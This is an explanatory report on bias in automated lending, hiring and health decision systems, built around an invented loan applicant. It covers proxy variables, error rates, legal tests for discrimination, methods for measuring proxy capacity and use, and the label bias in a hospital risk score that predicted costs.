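# Bias in automated decision systems: proxy variables, audits, and correcting past and future decisions

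## How an automated decision is made and where bias can enter

An automated decision system is a computer program whose output determines, or helps determine, how an organisation treats a person. Banks use these systems to grant or refuse credit, employers use them to sort job applications, and public agencies use them to select claims for inspection. Some systems consist of rules that officials or managers wrote by hand, while others are statistical models that analysts fit to records of earlier cases. Some organisations now also use language models, which are built from very large amounts of text and can assess a CV or a letter. Often a member of staff still makes the final decision.

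*Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe* (Xenidis, 2025) describes a risk score that the French family-benefits agency uses to choose whose claims to check, and an Austrian prototype that predicted jobseekers' chances of finding work. Researchers found that the Austrian prototype disadvantaged single mothers and jobseekers with a migration background, and fifteen organisations have challenged the French score before France's highest administrative court. Such systems can disadvantage a group even when nobody intends it and the data have no column for gender or ethnicity.

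### Sensitive attributes

A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as gender, ethnicity or disability, that decisions should not depend on, usually because the law protects it. For gender and ethnicity, the reasoning is mostly that the attribute does not itself affect whether somebody repays a loan or does a job well, and that lenders and employers excluded people because of it for generations. Disability is more complicated because an impairment sometimes does affect how a person performs a task, and identical treatment may then not be enough. Under Britain's *Equality Act 2010*, an employer or service provider whose practice puts a disabled person at a substantial disadvantage must take reasonable steps to avoid that disadvantage.

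The legal lists of protected characteristics differ between and within countries. The British Act has nine, among them sex, disability and race, which includes colour, nationality and ethnic or national origins. The European Convention on Human Rights has an open list that ends in "other status". In the United States, the list depends on the kind of loan. *Fair Lending*, from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, compares two statutes. The credit statute covers race, national origin, sex, marital status, age and income from public assistance, but not disability. The housing statute does cover disability, under the old word "handicap". So a disabled American can rely on the housing statute for a mortgage, but the credit statute does not cover disability for a car loan. Xenidis points out a similar gap in the European Union, where the equality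 directives do not cover disability discrimination in the purchase of goods and services.

### One application, from target to appeal

Leyla Demir is an invented loan applicant. She is 36, and her parents came from Turkey. She applies on a bank's website for a €9,000 loan to replace her car. She rents her flat and works 28 hours a week. Three years ago she fell ill and spent fourteen months off work, and the illness still limits how far she can walk. The form has no questions about her gender, ethnicity or health.

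Long before she applied, the bank had to choose a target, the recorded outcome that its model predicts, because no database records who is a "good customer". The bank chose default, which it defined as missing three monthly payments within two years. It could instead have chosen whether it eventually lost money on the loan. These outcomes differ for people who pay late but in full, as somebody waiting for a delayed disability benefit might, so counting missed payments marks down any group with many such people in it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) gives a parallel example from employment, in which a company defines a good worker as one who is rarely late. If staff with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further out, they do worse on that measure however well they work.

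The bank's training data, the past cases to which analysts fit a model, were the loans it had granted over eight years. If the loan officers who granted them turned away applicants with Turkish names unless their finances were spotless, the records contain few borrowers with Turkish names, and those few had unusually good finances. The problem is easier to see when the target is itself a past human judgement. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applicants, based on its own old admission files. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the earlier selectors had done so.

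The bank's system uses Leyla's income, weekly hours, months of unbroken employment, postcode and account history as input variables. Several of these are proxies, meaning they carry information about a sensitive attribute. Part-time hours carry information about gender, a postcode about ethnicity, and a fourteen-month gap in employment about disability. The bank's form has no field for rent history, so Leyla's eleven years of on-time payments don't count towards the decision.

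The model uses these inputs to compute a score, here an estimated 23% probability of default. A single formula works well only if each variable means much the same thing for everyone. Among the bank's past borrowers, a long gap in employment usually followed a dismissal, but Leyla's followed an illness, and she went back to her old job. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this kind of fault aggregation bias and gives the medical example of HbA1c, a blood-sugar measure whose meaning can differ between people of different ancestries.

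The bank turns the score into a decision by setting a threshold. This bank refuses applicants who score above 20%, a figure it chose by weighing the loss on a bad loan against the profit on a good one. With a threshold of 25%, Leyla would have got her car loan. Applying the same threshold to everyone can still affect some groups more than others. If part-time workers' scores cluster between 20% and 25%, the choice between those two thresholds mainly affects them, and therefore affects women more than men.

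Because her score is close to the threshold, the file goes to a loan officer for review. Unlike the model, he can ask about the gap. He can also see her name, and may have prejudices of his own. Or he may barely review the file. Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes a warning that reviewers often "rubber stamp" a prepared decision because they lack time, context or skill. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly describes an operator who treats the machine's rejection as final. This officer spends four minutes on the file and confirms the refusal.

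Those four minutes can matter legally. EU data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a decision that a person really reviews falls outside the restriction. But in a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, which Xenidis discusses, the EU's Court of Justice held that when a lender draws strongly on a score, calculating the score already counts as the automated decision.

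Instead of refusing Leyla, the bank could have offered her a smaller sum or a higher interest rate, so groups with equal approval rates can still get different terms. Because the bank refused her, she will never make or miss a payment to it, and its next training set will contain nothing about how she repays. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a decision-maker's actions determine which outcomes anyone later observes.

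To appeal, Leyla has to know what to dispute. A US lender must give a refused applicant the specific reasons or tell her that she can request them within 60 days, according to *What do I do if I think a lender discriminated against me?* by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer credit. In the leading European case, an Austrian company refused a woman a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrets and at first gave her little beyond her score, which showed very good credit despite the refusal. According to Xenidis, the Court of Justice held in 2025 that she had a right to an intelligible explanation of how the firm had used her data, and that a formula alone was not enough. It may be enough to tell an applicant how much different data would have changed the result. Leyla, for example,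 might be told that her score would have been 17% without the gap. Even a good appeal procedure helps only those who use it, and one that runs only by telephone excludes some deaf applicants from the start.

Bias can enter in these ways without machine learning. Suppose the bank scrapped its model and gave three points for a full-time job, two for two years of unbroken employment and one for owning a home, and lent to anyone with four points or more. Leyla, back at work for 22 months, gets none. The bank no longer needs training data, but the points reflect somebody's belief about who repays, the inputs are still proxies, and four points is still a threshold. Xenidis treats rule-based and learning systems together because both can perpetuate and amplify discrimination. One advantage of the short rule is that anyone with a copy can work out which line led to her being refused the loan.

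### Counting right and wrong decisions

Finding out whether a system errs more often against one group requires counting its errors. This is difficult for a lender, because it never learns which of the applicants it refused would have repaid. Suppose a bank lends to 100 applicants regardless of their scores and records which ones the model would have flagged for refusal. Two years later, each applicant falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the model flagged them and whether they repaid. "Positive" here means flagged, which is the unfavorable result for the applicant.

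| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 (true positives) | 10 (false positives) | 25 |
| Not flagged | 5 (false negatives) | 70 (true negatives) | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Five rates follow from the table, and they differ mainly in what stands under the line of the fraction.

| Rate | What it measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the group for whom the predicted outcome is true | 20 / 100 | 20% |
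| Selection rate | Share of the group that the system selects, here for refusal | 25 / 100 | 25% |
| False positive rate | Among people who repaid, the share wrongly flagged | 10 / 80 | 12.5% |
| False discovery rate | Among people flagged, the share flagged wrongly | 10 / 25 | 40% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group | 10 / 100 | 10% |

The last three rates all count the same ten people. The bank can truthfully announce that it wrongly flags one applicant in ten. A consumer group can reply, just as truthfully, that two in five of its refusals would be mistakes. Reports on real systems mix these figures up fairly often, so it helps to know how they hang together:

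false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − base rate) = 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.10

false positive share = false discovery rate × selection rate = 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10

The selection rate also needs a label, since the same bank selects 25% for refusal and 75% for a loan.

An auditor, who examines a system for such differences, fills in one table per group and compares them. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) gives an example where one threshold yields a precision of 90% overall but only 70% for a minority. Precision is the share of flagged people who are flagged correctly, so the false discovery rate is 10% overall and 30% for the minority. People disagree about which rates should be equal across groups, and in general they cannot all be equal at once.

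### Disparity, bias and unlawful discrimination

Suppose the bank's model flags 25 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women. This measured difference is called a disparity, and it is not enough on its own to establish why the difference exists or whether anyone did wrong.

People use the word "bias" in two senses. One is systematic error. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who defined statistical bias as "a systematic deviation caused by an inaccurate estimation or sampling process". If a model predicts that 30% of women will default and only 20% do, it is biased in this sense. The other sense is unjustified disadvantage, which even a perfectly accurate score can produce. For example, women in this pool may default more often than men because employers pay them less. *On the Societal Impact of Machine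 Learning* (2025) uses the term "historical bias" for cases where a relevant variable depends on a sensitive attribute "but in principle it should not". Statistical tests cannot establish that "should not", which the paper acknowledges requires a moral belief.

A model can also be biased without producing a disparity. If 10% of women and 20% of men default, but the model predicts a 20% default rate for both and flags 20% of each group, the selection rates match even though the model predicts twice the actual default rate for women.

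Unlawful discrimination is a legal finding, and the law recognises two main forms. In direct discrimination, somebody treats a person worse because of a protected characteristic. A bank that adds three points to every woman's estimated risk does this. American lawyers call it disparate treatment, and according to the OCC it requires no proof of prejudice. In indirect discrimination, a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification; the US term is disparate impact. Leyla's bank might refuse everyone without two years of unbroken full-time work. The rule is the same for all, but more women than men fail it. Under the *Equality Act 2010* the bank then has to show that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Avoiding bad loans is surely legitimate. Proportionality is harder to show if some other rule predicts default as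 well and shuts out fewer women. (For American credit the whole concept is in dispute: the CFPB removed it from its regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, in April 2026, and Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports a lawsuit over the change.)

Britain again has a separate provision for disability. Treating somebody unfavourably because of something that arises from a disability, such as Leyla's gap in employment, can be unlawful without the need to compare groups. The bank has a defence if it can justify the treatment, or if it did not know of the disability and could not reasonably have known. A lender that never asks about health may well be able to use the second defence.

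Legal cases often begin with a disparity, because claimants commonly use statistics to show that a neutral rule harms one group more, but the disparity does not decide the case. A loan officer who refuses one woman because she is a woman breaks the law even if that refusal creates no statistical disparity. Some systematic unfairness also falls outside the law. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that a system can sort people into new classes that match no protected characteristic, and most discrimination statutes do not apply to those classes.

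### Later decisions and past ones

If the bank discovers that its model overstates the risk of people who were off work through illness, it can refit the model, drop a variable or move the threshold. This is prospective correction, a change to the decision process that makes later decisions less biased. The next applicant with a gap like Leyla's will be assessed more fairly, but the change doesn't help Leyla, who may by now be paying a more expensive lender.

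Retrospective repair means finding the decisions already made under the biased process and reversing them, adjusting them or compensating for them. An appeal can do this for one person who complains, but repair on a larger scale has to reach people who never knew they had grounds to complain, and whom the bank may no longer be able to contact. To find them, the bank needs the old applications, the model version and threshold in force when each decision was made, and a way to distinguish refusals caused by the error from those that would have happened anyway.

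## How neutral variables stand in for sensitive attributes

Leyla Demir's bank left gender, ethnicity and health out of its model, an approach computer scientists call fairness through unawareness. It fails because other columns usually contain the same information in another form. *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) calls this a redundant encoding of the missing attribute. A first name often reveals gender, and a browsing history can too. A Dutch score for choosing which students' grants to check used the distance between a student's address and their parents' home, which carried information about migration background.

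Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan and 200 of them belong to an ethnic minority. Of these applicants, 160 of the 200 minority applicants and 80 of the other 800 live in District X.

| | Minority | Others | Total | Minority share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District X | 160 | 80 | 240 | 67% |
| Elsewhere | 40 | 720 | 760 | 5% |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 20% |

Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants, 20% of whom belong to a minority. If it refuses everyone from district X, it rejects 80% of the minority applicants and 10% of the others. Knowing that an applicant lives in district X raises the chance that she belongs to the minority from 20% to 67%. The rule excludes the minority less precisely than refusing people by ethnicity would, since it accepts 40 minority applicants and rejects 80 majority applicants.

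Such a rule can arise without anyone choosing it. Suppose 30% of minority applicants and 10% of majority applicants would default, wherever they live, perhaps because local employers lay off minority workers first. Then 56 of the 240 applicants in district X would default (23%), compared with 84 of the 760 elsewhere (11%). A model fitted to these records without the ethnicity column will associate living in district X with about twice the risk, although moving there changes nobody's risk. With the 20% threshold at Leyla's bank, the model would refuse every applicant from the district, including 80 majority applicants whose true risk is 10%.

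Deleting the postcode as well may not help for long. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2025) points out in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* that if the law banned one proxy, a learning algorithm would pick up others that correlate with the sensitive attribute, perhaps slightly less well, and the same would happen after the next ban.

A proxy can also be a combination of variables that look harmless individually. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) gives the example of the language a person speaks at home, which predicts whether they are an immigrant much better when combined with where they live. If a lender has 500 applicants in France and 500 in Portugal, and we assume for simplicity that the immigrants are exactly those who speak the other country's language at home, then home language and country of residence together identify every immigrant.

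| | Lives in France | Lives in Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks French at home | 450, no immigrants | 50, all immigrants |
| Speaks Portuguese at home | 50, all immigrants | 450, no immigrants |

Immigrants make up 10% of all applicants, 10% of the French speakers, 10% of the Portuguese speakers and 10% of the applicants in each country. Neither language nor country alone helps predict who is an immigrant, but the two together identify every immigrant.

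*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) calls a single variable that reveals a sensitive attribute a simple proxy, and a combination of variables that does so a complex proxy. In its example, a boys' school began to admit girls. Attendance alone is a poor guide to sex, because the school now has many female graduates, but everyone above a certain age who attended is a man. A model can learn a combination like this without any analyst noticing.

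### Definitions of proxy discrimination

Almost everyone condemns proxy discrimination, but they do not agree on what it is. Tschantz broke the definitions in the literature down into a few relationships between the variable, the sensitive attribute and the decision. Applied to district X, they look like this:

| Element | Meaning | District X |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | One can recover the attribute from the variable | Living there raises the chance of membership from 20% to 67% |
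| Use | The variable's value affects the decision | The same applicant would get a loan with another address |
| Target unused ("target" here means the sensitive attribute) | The system does not use the attribute itself | The data have no ethnicity column |
| Bottom-line impact | Decisions end up associated with the attribute | The bank refuses 80% of the minority and 10% of the others |
| Consequential use | Using the variable causes the impact | Without the postcode the gap disappears |
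| Capacity-induced use | The system uses the variable because it carries the attribute | The district predicts default only through ethnicity |
| Substitution | Leaving out the attribute causes the use of the variable | With ethnicity in the data, the model would ignore the district |

Consequential use, capacity-induced use and substitution each require one relationship to cause another. It isn't enough for both to exist. For example, a bank might use postcodes and refuse minority applicants more often, while the gap in refusals comes entirely from some other variable.

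Almost any interesting variable correlates a little with ethnicity, so the capacity to stand in for a sensitive attribute is a very weak test of whether a variable is a proxy. The association can also be measured in many ways and in many populations, so an auditor determined to call a variable a proxy can usually find a correlation to support the claim. Tschantz calls this "proxy fishing". A genetic test for the sickle-cell allele, for example, correlates with race, but it would be odd to call it a proxy for race when a doctor uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia.

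Income is a harder case because it predicts repayment and also correlates with ethnicity. Suppose 100 of 200 minority applicants and 200 of 800 other applicants have low incomes. Whatever their ethnicity, 30% of low earners default, compared with 10% of everyone else. A bank that refuses all low earners rejects 50% of minority applicants and 25% of the others. This policy counts as proxy discrimination under some definitions but not others.

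In *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) require a proxy to have both capacity (a strong association with the attribute) and use (an influence on the output). Their companion paper, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), describes breaking a program into parts and looking for an intermediate result that meets both conditions. Because they examine intermediate results as well as inputs, they can find a combination such as language and country. The association must hold in both directions, so the proxy has to predict the attribute and the attribute has to predict the proxy. Tschantz gives the example of a gym, where the locker room somebody uses is a proxy for sex but the individual locker is not, because knowing a person's sex is little help in guessing which locker they took. Income would be a weak proxy at most, since only a third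 of the low earners belong to the minority and only half of the minority are low earners. Even when the method finds a strong proxy, a person (the "normative judgment oracle") still has to decide whether its use is inappropriate.

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) starts from a diagram of what causes what. It defines a proxy as a variable that the sensitive attribute influences and that the modellers choose to label as a proxy. A system discriminates if setting the proxy to another value would change its predictions. The modellers may instead label a variable "resolving" if they think decisions can fairly depend on it even though the attribute influences it. A lender would surely call income resolving, because people repay loans out of income, while a campaigner might call it a proxy because employers underpaid the minority.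 Whether a system that relies on income counts as discriminatory therefore depends on which label the modellers chose.

Kilbertus accepts this, writing in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) that such deliberate judgement calls are "at the heart of our proposal". The diagram at least lets others see and dispute them. Recorded data could not replace them, because the 2017 paper shows that purely observational criteria cannot determine whether an attribute influences a prediction directly or only through resolving variables. Tschantz objects instead that a proxy need not be an effect of the attribute. For example, an employer who wants to avoid workers with high healthcare costs might require all staff to collect shopping carts. Good health explains both the willingness to collect carts and the low healthcare costs, but neither causes the other.

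In a 2020 article that Tschantz and Hellman both discuss, the legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz define proxy discrimination by capacity-induced use, meaning that the variable is useful because it carries information about the sensitive attribute. One can check this by comparing people within the same group. In the district example, 30% of minority applicants and 10% of other applicants default, whether or not they live in district X. The district doesn't help predict default within either group, so it is a proxy. In the income example, low earners default three times as often as other people within each group, so income is not a proxy, even if low incomes are much more common in one group. Prince and Schwarcz give the example of a life insurer that is barred from using genetic information, but whose model uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease.

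Unlike district X, real postcodes predict repayment partly through wealth and income, so they would still help predict it within each racial group. Hellman objects that the definition therefore misses redlining, the refusal of loans to whole neighbourhoods, which is the case most people think of first. This objection relies on a strict reading, in which the variable predicts *only* through the attribute. Tschantz quotes looser wording from Prince and Schwarcz, which requires the variable's usefulness to derive "at least in part" from the disparate impact. On the looser reading, most postcodes count as proxies, but so does income if ethnicity predicts repayment among people who earn the same.

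### When the use of a proxy is wrong or unlawful

Hellman doubts that examples can settle which definition is correct, because people use the word "proxy" in several ways, none of them mistaken. Hellman thinks it is more useful to ask when a decision based on the proxy should need the same justification as one based on the attribute itself. The answer depends on two older disputes about discrimination.

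Whether a neutral variable acts as a proxy for race depends partly on what it means to treat somebody worse "because of" race. If the phrase refers to a decision-maker's conscious reasons, machine-learning systems almost never discriminate by proxy, because they have no reasons. Only a person who picks a variable in order to exclude a group does so. US constitutional law takes roughly this view. In 1979 the Supreme Court ruled that Massachusetts's lifelong preference for veterans in state jobs was not sex discrimination, even though 97.7% of veterans were men, because the legislature had not adopted it in order to disadvantage women. If "because of" refers to causes, far more variables qualify. Race affects income and income affects loan decisions, so even income meets this part of the definition.

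The other dispute is about why the law protects some attributes and not others. Hellman argues that treating people differently by race or sex is more likely to demean them than doing so by, say, the first letter of their surname. On this view, a variable should count as a proxy only if using it conveys something similar to using the protected attribute itself. Marking down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, is much like marking down women. Postcode is a less clear case, and using it gets its meaning from the well-known history of racial exclusion in lending. Hellman does not apply this test to income, but refusing people because they earn too little conveys much less about ethnicity, so income would probably not count as a proxy.

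This account works poorly for the proxies that machine learning is most likely to produce. A combination of forty account variables may pick out most members of a minority, but it has no public meaning, and nobody feels demeaned by a pattern that nobody has noticed. For this reason, Larry Alexander and Kevin Cole, whose 1997 article Tschantz discusses, hesitated to condemn proxy discrimination while it stays hidden, though they expected somebody to notice it eventually. But applicants refused because of a hidden proxy still have no loan. Prince and Schwarcz emphasize this harm, arguing that a proxy can produce the outcomes that the law was meant to prevent.

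Weerts and colleagues ask when using a proxy counts as *direct* discrimination under European law. A lender can try to justify indirect discrimination but almost never direct discrimination, so a claimant who proves the direct kind is very likely to win. In their framework, the claimant has to show that the proxy is "inextricably linked" to the protected characteristic and that it contributed significantly to a worse outcome. In American law, disparate treatment mostly requires intent or an explicit classification, so most scholars have assumed that deleting the attribute is enough to avoid it.

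British judges find that a neutral criterion discriminates directly only if it corresponds exactly to a protected characteristic. Everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the characteristic, though it need not disadvantage everyone who has it. Pregnancy and sex are linked in this way. In *James v Eastleigh*, a council let people into its swimming pool free once they reached state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. The rule disadvantaged only men, so it discriminated directly, even though it made no difference to men of 40. District X fails this test because refusing its applicants also excludes 80 from the majority group.

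The EU's Court of Justice has been less consistent. It held that a workplace ban on large, conspicuous religious, political or philosophical signs can be direct discrimination, although some people wear them for political reasons. But in *Jyske Finans* (2017), it refused to infer ethnic origin from country of birth. Weerts and colleagues read the cases as requiring a nearly deterministic link between the criterion and the protected characteristic, which judges often test by asking whether the criterion would have applied to this person but for the characteristic. Low income fails this test because many people in every ethnic group have low incomes, so the bank would instead have to defend its income rule as possible indirect discrimination. The combination of boys' school and age would pass, but it is unclear how complex a combination the courts will accept.

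Critics object on philosophical grounds to the "but for" question, which requires a judge to imagine the same person with a different ethnicity and everything else unchanged. They argue that ethnicity cannot be changed on its own, because it consists partly of how a society treats people. The philosopher Lily Hu goes further and argues that some correlates of being Black are part of what it is, socially, to be Black. Hellman thinks this matters less in practice than it seems to. If an employer turns away wheelchair users, one can treat the refusal as disability discrimination without deciding whether a wheelchair is a proxy for disability or an aspect of it. Weerts and colleagues keep the "but for" question because courts use it, but they warn developers not to treat passing their tests as proof that a system does not discriminate.

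### Measuring capacity

Lenders need a way to find proxies among hundreds of variables. According to interviews cited in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), some American institutions keep green, yellow and red lists of variables, but practitioners complain that regulators have given them no concrete metric.

The simplest measure is correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relationship. The correlation between living in district X and belonging to the minority is 0.66. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Knowing a person's address reduces uncertainty about whether they belong to the minority from 0.72 bits to 0.45, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss.

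Measures of association such as mutual information average over everyone in a dataset, so they can hide a single value that reveals a lot about a sensitive attribute. Weerts and colleagues computed mutual information in the Adult dataset, a widely used extract of the 1994 US census with 48,842 people. Sex and household relationship scored 0.271 on a scale from 0 to 1, which looks modest, but 19,715 of the 19,716 people recorded as "husband" were men.

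Ceccon and colleagues measure many variables jointly by training a second model to predict the sensitive attribute from all the others. They report the model's AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. District X alone gives 0.85. Language and country together give 1 if the second model can learn how they interact, but 0.5 if it only adds up a separate effect for each. Weerts and colleagues therefore recommend using the same type of model for the check as for the decisions. A high joint AUC shows that a system could recover the sensitive attribute, but the harm also depends on other factors. In Ceccon and colleagues' experiments on seven datasets, proxies did the most damage when the training records also wrongly marked down the disadvantaged group.

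Sharma's test, from November 2026, looks for the single most revealing region of a variable. For a categorical variable a region is one value, such as a district, and for a numerical variable it might be a tenth of the records in order of size. The analyst calculates the group's share in each region and flags the variable if the largest share reaches a threshold T:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of all the records, and B is the strength of evidence that the analyst requires, meaning how many times more common the region must be among group members than among everybody else. District X is home to 80% of the minority and 10% of the others, so its evidence has strength 8. If the bank sets B at 8:

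T = (8 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.2 + 8 × 0.2) = 1.6 / 2.4 = 0.67

The minority share in district X is also 0.67, exactly equal to the threshold T, so the test flags it. If these 1,000 applicants were only a sample, the cautious version of the test would not flag it, because that version uses a lower confidence bound of about 0.62. A bank that required B = 19 would not flag it either, because T would rise to 0.83. Low income has a strength of only 2.

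A fixed cut-off for the share would be simpler but would treat small groups differently. A 95% cut-off requires evidence of strength 19 for a group that makes up half the population, but about 614 for a group that makes up 3%. Proxies for the smaller group would hardly ever meet the cut-off.

Sharma tried the test on 10,000 artificial records, 20% of them from the group. In one variable, membership was concentrated in a "local pocket", a tenth of the records near the middle of the range. With a built-in strength (γ) of 19, the test statistic, which is the largest group share found, was 0.78, while AUC was 0.52 and correlation 0.02. AUC and correlation measure whether membership rises or falls along the range, which a pocket in the middle hardly affects. The result is a little less impressive than it looks. At B = 19 the test's threshold is 0.83, so a lender using that setting would also have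 missed the pocket. And Cramér's V, an older measure of overall association, was 0.50, which would have led most analysts to look again.

The test was more clearly useful on the Adult data. Being born in the United States had more mutual information with Asian or Pacific Islander race than being born in China, India or Vietnam did, simply because the American-born category is so large. The test still flagged the Asian countries and not the United States.

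Sharma works for Upstart, an American company that runs an AI lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has patents pending on some of the methods, including a way to adjust flagged variables instead of deleting them. The test also depends heavily on the lender's choice of B. Sharma suggests basing B on variables that people already accept, such as credit scores, but a lender could use the same procedure to set B just high enough to keep any variable it wants. Because the test examines one variable at a time, language and country both pass easily, a limitation Sharma acknowledges for complex proxies in general.

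### Measuring use

A model can give no weight to a strong proxy among its inputs. To check whether it relies on the proxy, an auditor changes that input, keeps the others fixed and runs the model again. Without the gap in her employment, Leyla's score would fall below the bank's threshold, so the model uses the gap, and the gap determines the outcome in her case.

A test that changes one variable and holds everything else fixed can miss a model's indirect use of that variable. Weerts and colleagues describe a model for hiring programmers that gives almost no weight to an applicant's degree subject and a lot to years of programming experience. Changing the subject alone barely moves the score. But computer science students start programming earlier, so an applicant with a different subject would also have had different experience. Kilbertus and colleagues include such knock-on changes when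 they compare predictions, and by their test the model does use the subject. Their test can also miss use that the first test would detect, when two effects of the same variable cancel out.

When a proxy is complex, it may be unclear what to change. For example, a photograph contains information about skin colour in thousands of pixels, and it is hard to alter them realistically without altering anything else. Names and dialect in written applications raise related difficulties.

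Another check is to train the model twice, with and without the sensitive attribute. If the weight on a variable drops when the attribute is included, the variable was probably standing in for it. In the examples above, the weight on district X would fall to zero and the weight on income would not change. Tschantz warns that the check fails when two variables carry the same information, because some methods split the weight equally between them, and either one can look like a proxy for the other.

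These checks can establish that a proxy is in use without showing how much it matters. Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, measure its effect on insurance prices. Their starting point is that an accurate price which ignores gender is still an average of two prices which do not:

price(x) = (1 − h(x)) × cost of a man(x) + h(x) × cost of a woman(x)

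Here x stands for the customer's permitted characteristics and h(x) is the probability that a customer with those characteristics is a woman. The insurer need never calculate h, because a model that predicts costs well from x reproduces the average anyway. When a characteristic such as age changes, the price moves for two reasons. The expected costs of men and of women change, which is the direct effect, and so does the probability that the customer is a woman:

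proxy effect = change in h per unit of x × (cost of a woman − cost of a man)

The proxy effect is zero if the characteristic carries no information about gender, or if gender makes no difference to costs once the insurer knows the characteristic. In the loan examples, income has no proxy effect because ethnicity makes no difference to default among people with equal incomes. District X, however, affects predicted risk only as a proxy for ethnicity. The probability of belonging to the minority is 61 percentage points higher there, and the groups' default rates differ by 20 points, so the difference in predicted risk is 0.61 × 0.20, or about 12 points.

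Abootalebi and colleagues applied this to two insurance portfolios. In a motor portfolio, women cost about 33% less than men with the same other characteristics, and the share of women fell slightly with age. For a policy that would cost €120 for a man and €81 for a woman, those estimates imply that an extra year of age adds roughly nine cents because age partly stands in for gender. The direct effect of age was far larger. When they made the link between age and gender about ten times stronger, the proxy effects grew about tenfold but were still smaller than the direct ones.

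Their other portfolio covered about 172,600 policyholders and had only categorical characteristics, so they converted the categories into continuous coordinates and added up the effects along the path from one category to another. They changed one characteristic at a time for 1,000 policyholders. The median direct change was 9.6% of the average premium, and the median proxy change was 0.24%. One category lowered the price directly but raised it slightly by proxy, because women were more common in it and had somewhat more expected claims.

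These small effects are reassuring for the two insurers, but the other characteristics predicted gender poorly in both portfolios (their joint AUC was 0.62 in the larger one). In a segregated city, such characteristics could predict ethnicity much better, and the effects could be larger. The method also requires records of the sensitive attribute, even though the pricing model never uses them.

### Explaining a single decision

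An applicant cannot learn from averages across a portfolio how her own case was decided. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI Systems* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) uses explanations that list just enough facts about a person to guarantee the decision, whatever the other facts are. If such a list leaves out gender, changing the applicant's gender cannot change the result.

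Sonna and Grastien give an example based on a German credit dataset. Yahya, an invented male applicant, gets a good credit rating, and the explanation lists his age, savings, loan duration, marital status (single) and loan purpose (buying a car). Gender is not listed, so the decision looks neutral. But the dataset contains no single women who applied for a car loan, so the explanation can only apply to men. Sonna and Grastien count this as proxy discrimination. They also prove that when such proxies exist, two systems can make the same decision for every real applicant even though only one uses gender in its formula. Flipping the gender of imaginary applicants would flag only one of the systems as discriminatory.

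The method is weak because it flags an explanation only if everyone the explanation covers shares the sensitive attribute. A single woman with a car loan in the data would clear Yahya's explanation, even if 99 in 100 of the people it covered were men. Such women may also be missing only because of how the bank or the researchers recorded the data. The method also requires knowing who else an explanation applies to. Leyla's explanation would include her fourteen months off work, but to show that the gap stands in for disability, she would need figures on how many people with such gaps are disabled. Her bank has none because it never asked about health.

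## How the chosen target and past decisions skew the data

Leyla Demir's bank could remove every proxy from its model and still treat some groups unfairly, because the outcome the model predicts may be a poor measure of what matters. Computer scientists call the outcome recorded for each person a label, and they use the term label bias when labels differ systematically from what the organisation wants to know. For example, a hospital wants to know who is ill, but the data it has on hand are patients' bills.

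### Spending as a stand-in for medical need

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are scarce, so hospitals use commercial risk scores to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the scores that one widely used tool gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45%.

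The tool did not use race. Its target was a patient's total medical costs in the following year, which it predicted about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, those costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

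Hospitals and doctors spend $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles, such as transport, childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. An accurate forecast of costs therefore understates how ill Black patients are.

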